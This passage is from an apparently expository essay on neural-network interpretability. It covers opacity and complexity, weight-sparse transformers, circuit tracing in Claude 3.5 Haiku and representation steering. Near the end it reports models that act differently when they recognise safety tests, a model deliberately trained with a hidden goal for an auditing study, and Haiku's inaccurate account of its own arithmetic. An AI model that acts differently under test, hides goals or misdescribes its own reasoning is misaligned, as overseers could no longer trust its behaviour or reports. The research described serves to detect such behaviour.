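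People can also understand a good deal about a network without being able to estimate its performance. ARC's explanation of five neurons, for example, is enough to work out that if neuron 4 were stuck at zero, neuron 2 would also stay near zero, and this part of the network would lose its record of the largest number.

A mechanistic estimate is therefore a poor definition of human understanding, but it is a good test of an explanation that a person already has. The account of the five neurons leaves out most of what determines how often the network is right. This gap is easy to miss because the account is clear and fits the weights well, but it becomes obvious when we try to derive the figure of 95.3% from the account. The explanation of the ten-parameter network passes the same test, and a patient reader can follow every step from the weights to the error rate of 1 in 13,000.

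## Whether complexity alone makes a mechanism opaque

A network with 432 parameters has so far defeated every attempt to explain it fully, while engineers can explain processors with billions of transistors. Size therefore can't be the only reason people find some mechanisms opaque. But "complex" doesn't just mean "large". A mechanism can be complex in at least four ways:

- It has many parts, such as neurons, weights or transistors.
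- It has to handle many cases, meaning different inputs or situations.
- Its shortest description is long. This is the smallest number of bits from which somebody could reconstruct the mechanism exactly.
- Its parts interact densely, so each part affects many others, and its effect depends on what the others are doing.

### High complexity without opacity, and the reverse

| Kind of complexity | High, but easy to understand | Low, but opaque |
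|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | A processor with a known design | The 432-parameter network |
| Number of cases | Adding two 32-bit numbers | Rule 30, from one starting row |
| Length of shortest description | Looking up a number in a telephone directory | Rule 30 |
| Density of interaction | Deciding an election by majority vote | Rule 30 |

Nobody can shorten a telephone directory much, because the numbers follow hardly any pattern. But a child can learn to use the directory, because all the entries work in the same way and none affects another. In an election between two candidates, whether one ballot changes the result depends on all the others, yet the rule that the candidate with more votes wins explains every result.

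Rule 30 is one of the simple programs that the physicist Stephen Wolfram began studying in the 1980s. It works on a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours:

next = left XOR (current OR right)

The first row is a single 1 with 0s on both sides, and the next three are 111, 11001 and 1101111. The middle cells of the first eight rows are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. In 2019, Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether there is a shortcut to the later values in this column. Anyone can learn the rule, so the mechanism isn't opaque in every respect. But as far as anyone knows, the best answer to why the middle cell has a certain value after a thousand steps is a trace of about half a million cells.

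Opacity also depends on what a person already knows. An engineering student can learn how the chip in Jonas and Kording's study works, although the study's analyses did not reveal how. The chip is equally complex in both cases, so its complexity can't explain the difference.

However, the engineering student had a fairly short account of the chip to learn. Some neural networks may have no such account.

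### The argument from limited attention

The best argument that complexity can make a network opaque to everyone has two premises:

- People can take in only a limited amount of information.
- Some trained networks have no description that is both short and accurate.

It follows that nobody can take in an accurate description of these networks, however long they study them.

Lillicrap and Kording defend a version of this argument. They allow that people may one day find ways to reason about systems that have no compact description, but say that meaningful understanding has always required one so far. They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Go has more than 10 to the power of 10⁴⁸ possible games, of which roughly 10¹⁶⁰⁰ are reasonably likely. They think good play in Go needs a huge number of rules,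 each adding a little, so any short list would leave out rules that together would improve play a great deal. Writers of instruction books have long tried to reduce Go to a manageable set of rules, largely without success.

Lillicrap and Kording make the same point about recognising objects. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. No general principle would let anyone deduce these facts. Lillicrap and Kording cite estimates that people can recognise about 30,000 categories of object and know over a megabyte of information about their own language. A network that matches human performance has to store a comparable amount of information, and most of it comes from the training data, which is why the training code can be so much shorter than the list of weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly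 write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that designers specify how models learn but not what they learn.

Lillicrap and Kording think it is misleading to compare a neural network to a gas, which physicists can describe by its temperature and pressure without following each molecule. Gas molecules are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and have a memory that goes back to birth. The weights of a trained network also differ from one another and reflect its whole training history. Lillicrap and Kording add that attempts to compress networks for recognising photographs had not readily got below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that people could not make sense of even the compressed networks.

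### Whether a short description exists

Go is a weaker example of complexity making a mechanism opaque than it seems, because a network that plays it can have a short description. In 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, without human games. Its millions of weights can be described exactly and fairly briefly by the rules of Go, the training code, its settings and the random numbers it started from, which a short program can generate. Anyone with enough computing power could reconstruct the weights from this description, provided that the additions happened in the same order, but the description wouldn't explain why the network prefers one move to another.

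The argument's second premise should therefore be that some networks have no accurate description that is both short and quick enough for a person to use. This version is more plausible but hard to establish.

Most possible functions, like the one with coin-toss outputs, have no short description, because there are far fewer short descriptions than functions. But training selects a network for doing a task well rather than choosing a function at random, and many tasks have a pattern that the network can use.

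Failing to find a short description of a particular network doesn't prove that none exists, because no general procedure can find the shortest description of every object. The weights of the modular addition network showed no obvious sign of clock arithmetic until researchers looked for it. Still, a long failed search is some evidence that there is no short description to find. If a usable summary of expert Go existed and were easy to find, someone would probably have written it by now.

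Lillicrap and Kording concede that a compact description of trained networks may yet be found. They suggest that a good test of such a description is whether we could use it to write a powerful network directly, without training one. ARC passed this test on a tiny scale when its analysis of the ten-parameter network led to a better network built by hand. Nobody has done the same for networks that recognise photographs or play Go.

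Even a network that stores a vast number of unrelated facts might not be opaque. If it stored and looked up every fact in the same way, a person could understand it as they understand a telephone directory, without memorising the entries. The number of facts makes the description long, but whether it also makes the network hard to understand depends on how the network stores and uses them.

### Explanations that are too long to understand

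Erasmus and colleagues, who separate explaining from understanding, object on different grounds. They examine four philosophical accounts of explanation and find that none limits how complicated an explanation can be. On one account, for example, explaining something means identifying, without gaps, the entities and activities that regularly produce it. An explanation of how cells make proteins names the ribosomes and other molecules involved and describes how they bind and move. An explanation of a network's output could name its neurons and describe how they multiply and add. Adding a million neurons would make the explanation longer, but it would still be an explanation.

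They are right about this, but the argument from limited attention is about understanding, which they agree that added complexity can defeat.

Their account of interpretation is more useful here. They define interpreting as using one explanation to produce another that is easier to understand. On this view, interpretation starts from the weights and the arithmetic, and a network may be opaque only because nobody has interpreted it yet. The definition doesn't guarantee that every network can be interpreted.

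### Parts that interact weakly

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, was more hopeful about large systems. In "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962), he argued that many are nearly decomposable, meaning they consist of groups whose members interact strongly with one another and only weakly with other groups. One of his examples is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperatures within a room even out quickly, while differences between rooms last much longer. To predict how heat will move between rooms, we need only each room's average temperature.

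This kind of organisation greatly reduces how much a person has to consider at once. A system of 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs that might interact. If the parts form 100 groups of ten, there are 45 pairs within each group, or 4,500 in total. Treating each group as a single unit adds 4,950 pairs of groups. The person can also study one group at a time.

Simon also used two imaginary watchmakers to argue that such systems should be common. Both make watches with 1,000 parts, and an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever its maker is interrupted. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, then combines ten of those at a time, while Tempus adds all 1,000 parts one at a time. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption at each step, Hora completes about nine in ten of the units he starts, and Tempus completes about one watch in 23,000 attempts. Systems that form from stable smaller pieces are therefore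 much more likely to be completed.

Simon's argument may not apply to neural networks. Training usually adjusts all the weights together rather than assembling finished pieces, and pausing it doesn't undo the progress made so far. Nothing in the procedure directly rewards keeping two groups of neurons separate. Simon thought that important complex systems without a hierarchical structure might largely escape our understanding, so he might not have expected people to understand networks that lack one.

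Wolfram's "What's Really Going On in Machine Learning? Some Minimal Models" (2024) describes trained systems in which he finds no such structure. Some are grids of cells, each of which can take a small number of values. Each cell applies one of two simple rules to the values of a few neighbouring cells in the row above. Training switches the rule of a randomly chosen cell and keeps the change unless the result gets worse. Grids trained this way can learn simple functions. Wolfram reports that grids from different training runs work in visibly different ways, and he sees no mechanism in them that can be described more briefly than by listing the steps. He compares training to building a wall from irregular stones that happen to fit together.

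Wolfram's grids show that discrete values and local connections don't make a trained system easy to read. They are weaker evidence that no simpler account of the system exists. The circuit in ARC's example of surprise accounting also looked random, until somebody noticed that one half was the negation of the other. Still, Wolfram's explanation for the disorder is reasonable. Training selects for correct outputs, so if disorganised solutions far outnumber organised ones, it will often find a disorganised one.

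The 432-parameter network also supports Simon's view that the pattern of interaction matters. The five neurons that ARC could explain have mostly simple connections, while most of the others have denser ones.

### Training networks with few connections

If dense interaction is a large part of what makes networks opaque, forcing a network to have few connections should make it easier to understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small language models on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each part of the model to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

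They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it while the rest of the model's activations were held at their average values. They measured a circuit's size by its number of edges, the nonzero weights that connect its components. At any given level of performance on the tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

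The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early layer computes two numbers for each token. The first is positive for any opening quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark, then copies the second number to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model writes.

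Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. This method can fail on long lists because the extra tokens lower the average. Suppose each opening bracket scores 1, other tokens score 0, and the threshold is 0.1. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, so the circuit would miss the nesting. Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would cause this error, and they did. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. An explanation that correctly predicts a surprising mistake is much more convincing than one that only fits the examples used to find it.

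In one comparison, widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made it better at predicting code and made its circuits smaller. The wider model had more neurons and channels, but fewer connections for each. So in these models, adding parts made the computation easier to untangle as long as the connections became sparser.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, and for a model of a given size, removing more weights makes it worse at predicting code. Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They chose three circuits to explain by hand because these looked simple, and each took about a day of work. They also admit that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", which is close to what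 Lillicrap and Kording suspect.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A small circuit is useful only if it reflects how the full model works. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) mostly reproduces the result that sparse models have smaller circuits, but finds that the search for circuits can return ones the model doesn't use.

In one test, Drori searched for a circuit that writes "is" after a sentence opening with a man's name and "when" after one with a woman's name. The model had no reason to learn this nonsense task, yet about 30 nodes did it with over 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing between "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes. Holding most of a model's components at fixed values changes how the rest behave, so a search with enough components to choose from can create a circuit that wasn't already in the model.

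Another test used sentences with two names, where the model had to choose the pronoun matching the first. In the sentences Drori used for the search, one name was always male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed by using only the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. The full model can't have relied on this shortcut, because it was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender. But many of the 77 successful searches returned circuits that failed almost completely on these same-gender sentences.

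These results count against the method of finding circuits, but Drori doesn't take them as evidence against training sparse models. Drori's searches also set unused activations to zero instead of to their averages, which gave smaller but possibly less faithful circuits. With averages, the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examine one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. They remove a weight, find where in a text the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then test the rule by putting the weight back only where the rule applies, which must undo at least 75% of the damage from removing it. Putting the weight back everywhere else may undo at most 25%. The rule must also work reliably on text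 that the language model hasn't seen.

About 15% of the nonzero weights that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled from one of Gao and colleagues' models passed the test, as did 9.6% from a sparse model that Drori trained. In two ordinary models, the figures were 1.5% and 0.4%. Weights passed much more often in the sparse models, but most still failed. Some of the failures may have a simple explanation that the test can't detect, because, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out, their rules can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". Even when a rule passes, we learn only when the weight matters. One weight in the model trained on code, for example, matters mainly at the words "import" and "from", but we would still have to work out what it contributes.

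Removing connections after training seems to help much less. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from networks that classify photographs, then trained the networks further to recover some of the lost accuracy. The remaining weights fell into more clearly separated groups, and a measure of this separation rose from 0.27 in the original network to 0.54 with 70% of the weights removed and 1.03 with 90% removed. However, the circuits for recognising particular classes, such as alligators, did not shrink. They contained 15% of the nodes on average in the original network and were slightly larger in the networks pruned by Zhang's main method.

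Zhang's networks and tasks differ too much from those of Gao and colleagues for a direct comparison. But a likely reason for the different results is that Gao and colleagues' models had to learn the task with few connections, while Zhang's had already learned it with many. Weights that separate neatly into groups, as Simon's account would favour, are therefore not enough to show that a network makes each decision in a simple way.

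Other research suggests that parts of ordinary networks may be less tangled than researchers thought. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that the neurons of ordinary language models describe their computations as sparsely as features extracted with a separately trained network. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which studies a small model trained on children's stories, a circuit of 20 neurons was enough to reproduce at least 95% of the model's confidence in the next word for 14 of 16 prompts. For some prompts, however, removing the circuit left much of that confidence intact, so the model must have had another way to reach the same word. An explanation based on such a circuit would correctly describe one way the model reaches the word, but it would wrongly suggest that the model depended on that circuit.

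### How hard it is to find an explanation

Even if a short explanation of a network exists, finding it might take an impractical amount of computing. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies how the difficulty of answering questions about a model grows with the model's size. It compares three kinds of model with binary inputs and outputs: decision diagrams (which generalise decision trees), single neurons, and multilayer ReLU networks.

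| Question about a model | Decision diagrams | Single neurons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the output? | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs guarantee the output? | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most k inputs that guarantees the output? | NP-complete | Easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the missing inputs give the output 1? | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

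"Easy" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Computer scientists believe, but haven't proved, that no method is this fast for any of the other entries. They also believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

The third question is easy for a single neuron because its inputs add up. Suppose a neuron has weights 5, 3 and 1, outputs 1 when the weighted sum is at least 4, and has all its inputs set to 1. To find the smallest set of inputs that guarantees this output, we start with the input that contributes most. The first input contributes 5, which is enough whatever the others are, so the smallest set contains only that input.

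Networks with several layers are harder because they can compute any logical formula. For inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(1 − x) is a NOT gate and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is an AND gate, and these two are enough to build every other gate. A fast method that worked for all networks would therefore solve logical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Barceló and colleagues show, under an unproved assumption and with a limit on the precision of the weights, that the first question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

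Overall, the results agree with the common view that neural networks are harder to interpret than simpler models. But they measure opacity poorly. The third question is NP-complete even for decision trees, in which anyone can follow a decision from start to finish, and counting is #P-complete even for a single neuron. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and say that it depends largely on how people respond to a model.

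Searching for circuits raises a similar problem. A network with n components has 2ⁿ possible sets of components, and the network Zhang studied has 74,160 nodes. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that many versions of this search are intractable for ordinary layered networks, but that some more modest versions are not. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) reported in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* that understanding circuits would remain computationally hard even if many other obstacles disappeared, and that settling for approximate answers would not avoid the difficulty.

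These are mostly worst-case results. They show that, under the usual assumptions, no efficient method works for every network, but the hard cases may be networks that encode difficult logical puzzles. Worst-case proofs don't establish whether training produces hard cases rarely or regularly. Researchers can sometimes make the search easier by designing the network for it, as Jia and Rinard did when they trained binary networks to be easy to verify.

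The results also describe how difficulty grows with size, so they don't show that any particular network is impossible to explain. For the 432-parameter network, the obstacle might be that nobody has thought of the right idea. People rarely need the smallest possible circuit or set of inputs, since a slightly larger one may be just as easy to understand.

A perfect search would not be enough either. Drori's searches easily found small circuits that did the task, but some of those circuits did it differently from the model. A faster search would have found the same wrong circuits sooner, because the researcher had asked only for a small circuit with the right outputs.

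## Which level interpretability researchers aim for

Small circuits with the right outputs are easy to find, so researchers need a clearer idea of what they are looking for. Barez and colleagues divide the field into six research programmes with different goals and assumptions. Much of the disagreement is about whether to start from a network's smallest parts or from its overall behaviour, and about how much of the network an explanation must cover.

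### Building up from features and circuits

Bottom-up researchers start with low-level components, match them to parts of an algorithm that a person can understand, and work upwards. A participant in the online discussion *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* defines all of mechanistic interpretability roughly this way. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues gave the approach its modern form by describing networks in terms of features and circuits. A feature might be an edge in a picture, or a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They list three assumptions behind this work: features are the basic unit of analysis, a network's weights connect them into circuits, and the same features and circuits occur in different networks.

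This would be much easier if each feature had its own neuron, but a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in its activations. For example, two neurons whose activations can be negative have room for three features, A, B and C, with directions 120 degrees apart:

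A = (1, 0)
B = (−0.5, 0.87)
C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, we multiply each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and add the results. If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0), which gives readings of 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. A ReLU then removes the negative readings. If A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), so A and B each read about 0.5 and C reads −1. If all three are present, they cancel out to (0, 0), which the network can't distinguish from none being present. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once. It also makes single neurons hard to interpret, because an activation of −0.5 in the first neuron could mean B or C.

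Researchers recover the directions by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. By mid-2024 they had done this for models with billions of parameters. The share of loss recovered can overstate how well the rewritten activations work. A thread in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* gives a hypothetical example of a model whose loss is 2 normally, 3 with the rewritten activations, and 13 with the activations set to zero. The autoencoder has "recovered" 10 of the 11 points of loss, or 91%, but the rise from 2 to 3 means that the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token falls from about 14% to 5%.

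Other bottom-up researchers break up the weights instead of the activations. In the podcast interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (AXRP, 2025), Sharkey describes writing all of a network's parameters as one long vector and splitting it into components.

### Tracing the steps of a language model

Anthropic's circuit tracing applies the bottom-up approach to a commercial language model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A transformer has attention layers, which move information between tokens, and neuron layers, which process each token separately. The researchers build a replacement model that keeps the attention layers but uses features instead of neurons. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate the output of every neuron layer.

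Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder's imitation of layer 3, for example, is

ŷ₃ = D₁a₁ + D₂a₂ + D₃a₃

where a₁ lists the activations of the features at layer 1, and D₁ contains the weights that determine what they add to layer 3. Training reduces the squared difference between each imitation and the real output, plus a penalty for feature activity. The penalty keeps the number of active features down to around a hundred per token.

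Ameisen and colleagues tested how often the replacement model chose the same next token as the original, a small research model with 18 layers. With their largest transcoder for this model, which had 10 million features, the choices matched 50% of the time. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This left out the easiest cases, so the figure isn't the match rate for ordinary text. It also doesn't apply to Anthropic's commercial models.

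To study a particular prompt, the researchers add the transcoder's errors back in and fix the attention patterns at their original values. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original. This match is no evidence that the features are right because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, the error terms include whatever the transcoder misses.

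Once the researchers fix the attention patterns, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, error terms and the tokens. They draw these contributions as a graph, which can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes but reduces the explained behaviour by only 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers group related features by hand to make a diagram that a person can follow.

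*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin", and there is also a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". This test is similar to an interchange intervention and is much better evidence than the graph alone.

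They also found signs of planning. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Changing these features at the line break affected the final word, but changing them at other tokens did not. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

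These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even for those prompts they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows two parallel calculations. The first estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The second finds the last digit, using a feature that acts like an entry in an addition table: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, which is the model's answer.

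The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. Its reply described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The graph contains no such procedure, so a model can describe a correct method for a problem without having used it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and that its method of adding developed separately during training.

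The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. One is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. Counting volumes from 1959 gives 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. This strengthens the case that the feature is part of the model's computation, since it explains behaviour well outside the original problem.

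Lindsey and colleagues use such discoveries to argue for working from the bottom up. Simpler tools may be enough to test a guess about how a model works, but the researchers expect guessing to become harder as models improve. They say many of their results surprised them, though they admit they didn't record their expectations in advance. When the method works, an experienced user can often spot the main mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes.

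The main objection to bottom-up work is complexity, and much of the evidence for this objection comes from Lindsey and colleagues. They conclude that a faithful description of the model's mechanisms apparently requires an "overwhelmingly large causal graph", and their diagrams are readable because people have left out most of that graph.

### Whether the replacement works like the original

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a traced explanation primarily explains the replacement. It holds for the original only if the replacement is faithful. Researchers judge this by comparing outputs, but two networks can have the same outputs and work differently, as the staircase and exclusive-or networks showed. The objection is weaker where researchers have intervened on the original model, as they did with Texas and California. Even then, some of the predicted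 effects on other features follow automatically from how researchers intervene, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to effects on the model's final output.

The transcoder's design can also make the graph show one step where the original model takes two. Suppose the original model detects a word at layer 1 and uses the result at layer 2 to compute something else. A layer 1 feature in the transcoder can contribute directly to the output of layer 2, so a single feature could imitate both steps. Training may favour this because it needs fewer active features.

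*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. That test used a narrow set of prompts, so the result isn't directly comparable to the earlier 50% figure. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to an image generator. When all 32 of its neuron layers were replaced, without correcting the errors, the pictures kept their overall composition and style but lost accuracy in textures, small objects and sharp edges. An explanation based on this replacement might account for where a dog appears in a picture but not for the texture of its fur.

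The original graphs also leave out why the model attends to one token rather than another. They show what information moves between tokens, with the attention patterns taken as given. Anthropic's interpretability researchers published a follow-up on the Transformer Circuits Thread that adds an account of how features produce those patterns. This let them confirm some explanations they previously could not check.

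### What a model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a different way to examine a model. Their "Jacobian lens" finds the directions in a layer's activations that make the model more likely to write a given word, now or later. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in its activations h would affect the final layer's, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

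J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

Researchers then convert Jh into a score for every word or piece of a word the model can write. A high-scoring word may describe the model's progress through a task rather than what it is reading about. For example, "halfway" scored highly while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) discuss the results, at Anthropic's invitation, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The representations that the lens identifies account for less than 10% of the variance in any layer. In one experiment, the researchers swapped the model's representation of "Spanish" for "French" while it read a Spanish passage. The model said the passage was in French when asked, but still wrote in Spanish when it continued the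 passage. It must therefore have had other information about the language that the swap didn't affect.

Dehaene and Naccache connect this to the addition example. They say the model's explanation of how it adds may be wrong because the addition takes place outside the part of its processing that it can report, but that this isn't yet well documented. The lens can reveal intermediate results in arithmetic. When the model silently worked out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the lens showed 9 and then 7, but it didn't show how the model squared 3.

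The lens complements circuit tracing. It produces short lists of words that anyone can read, but these describe the model's internal states, not the mechanism that produces them. Unless researchers extend it, the lens works only for concepts that correspond to single tokens. Its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable.

### Working down from representations

Top-down researchers start with a concept or behaviour, such as honesty, and look for where the network represents it. The main example, according to He and colleagues, is representation engineering, in which researchers find a network's representation of a concept and edit it. One way to find the representation is to train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations to predict, for example, whether a statement is true. If the probe is a weighted sum, its weights give a direction, and researchers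 can add that direction to the activations, which is called steering, to see whether the behaviour changes.

The best argument for starting at this level is that some patterns aren't visible in the individual parts. Birds in a flock steer towards the average heading of their neighbours, and nobody could discover this rule by studying one bird. He et al. also mention the worm *C. elegans*. Scientists have mapped all its neurons and their connections, but the map alone doesn't explain how the worm behaves.

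Barez and colleagues cite research that successfully used steering to control whether models refuse requests. Successful steering is better evidence than an accurate probe, because a network may contain information it never uses. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, describe a trade-off with probes like the one between linear and non-linear translations: a complex probe can learn the task itself, while a simple one may miss part of what the network represents.

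Steering also assumes that a concept lies along a straight line. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* gives a counterexample with a simulated car on a hill. Moving the activations in a straight line from one car position to another garbles the model's output along the way, and the car sometimes jumps to an unrelated position. The circle of numbers in the modular addition network shows why this can happen, since the straight line between opposite numbers passes through the centre, which doesn't represent any number.

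The main objection to the top-down approach, which Lindsey and colleagues raise in favour of bottom-up work, is that researchers may miss whatever they didn't think to look for. Someone looking for carrying in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, might have found a probe that predicted the carried digit and concluded that the model adds as people do at school. However, bottom-up researchers make assumptions too, since they assume that sparse features are the right parts to look for.

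### Using several levels at once

He et al. argue that researchers need all three of Marr's levels, because findings at one level limit what can be true at the others. In their example of deception, the top-level task is to define lying for an AI system and work out when it would serve the system's goals. The middle-level task is to find out how the model represents the truth and decides whether to say it, and the bottom-level task is to find the components that carry this out. He et al. think that research has concentrated on the bottom level and neglected the top one. Without a definition of lying, a researcher who finds a "deception circuit" can't be sure what the circuit does.

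*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) shows what the top level can contribute. A language model is trained to predict the next token, which suggests that it will do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where that shouldn't matter. When GPT-4, a model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% if the answer was 29. It decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

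This is a surprising prediction, and nobody had to look inside the model to make it. But it doesn't explain how the model counts, or why it fails on one list of 29 letters and succeeds on another.

Davies and Khakzar doubt that Marr's levels tell us much about a trained network until somebody has interpreted it. Without interpretation, they say, we can only call its activations the representations and its forward pass the algorithm, which is true of every network and therefore uninformative. They add that earlier uses of Marr's levels in machine learning, including Hamrick and Mohamed's, mostly describe the learning process rather than what the network has learned.

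Davies and Khakzar are right about the middle level. Researchers had to work out what some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's features represent before they could claim that it combines an estimate with a last digit. The top level depends less on interpretation, as the counting example shows. They could reply that the training objective also belongs to the learning process. That is fair, but the prediction was about the trained model, and it was correct.

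### Complete understanding or useful results

Researchers who agree on where to start may still disagree on how much understanding to aim for. In late 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind argued for a pragmatic approach, which Barez and colleagues summarise. Pragmatic researchers choose tasks that they can test on today's models and that should help make future models safe, then use whatever methods work best. They may simply prompt the model without examining its internals. Their main argument is that people can achieve a great deal without full understanding.

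Models can behave differently when they recognise a safety test. Researchers found a direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations associated with this recognition and used steering to suppress it, so they could see how the model behaved without it. They didn't need to explain how the model recognises tests. In another study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to discover it. Because the researchers already knew the goal, they could compare how well the teams' methods worked.

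The participants in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* who favour immediately useful projects argue that usefulness is a simple test of whether the field is making progress, whereas an explanation can seem illuminating and still be wrong.

Supporters of ambitious interpretability want a complete account of how a model works. Barez and colleagues attribute the recent case for it to Gao, who led the research on weight-sparse transformers. The best argument is that partial understanding can't rule out a dangerous mechanism in the part nobody has examined. To address the worry that progress may be illusory, Gao proposes measuring explanations, for instance by testing whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Researchers would begin with lenient tests and make them stricter as their methods improve. Gao accepts that current tools fall far short of complete understanding.

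Lindsey and colleagues' assessment of their own method supports part of this argument. They say the method would very likely miss important computations, so failing to find a problem should make us only slightly more confident that a model is safe. Partial methods can show that a model has a hidden goal, because one good piece of evidence is enough, but they are much worse at showing that it has none.

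Complete understanding may not be achievable, or may not be the best use of researchers' time. If it takes decades, a method that finds half of all hidden goals now could prevent more harm. The main objection to the pragmatic approach is that success on today's tasks may not carry over to more capable models. A steering method might stop working, and researchers who didn't know the mechanism behind it would have little warning.

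Barez and colleagues describe four other programmes, which can be either ambitious or pragmatic:

- Developmental interpretability studies how a network's internal structure forms during training.
- Interpretability across time tries to predict and change what training will produce, which is close to Lillicrap and Kording's emphasis on learning rules.
- Introspective interpretability trains models to explain themselves. The addition example shows why researchers have to check those explanations independently, though special training can make them more accurate.
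- Automated interpretability uses AI systems to do the explaining. For example, one model describes a feature after reading texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active.

None of these settles how complete an explanation must be. ARC's standard is among the most demanding, but it doesn't require any person to understand the result.

### Whether higher-level descriptions always leak

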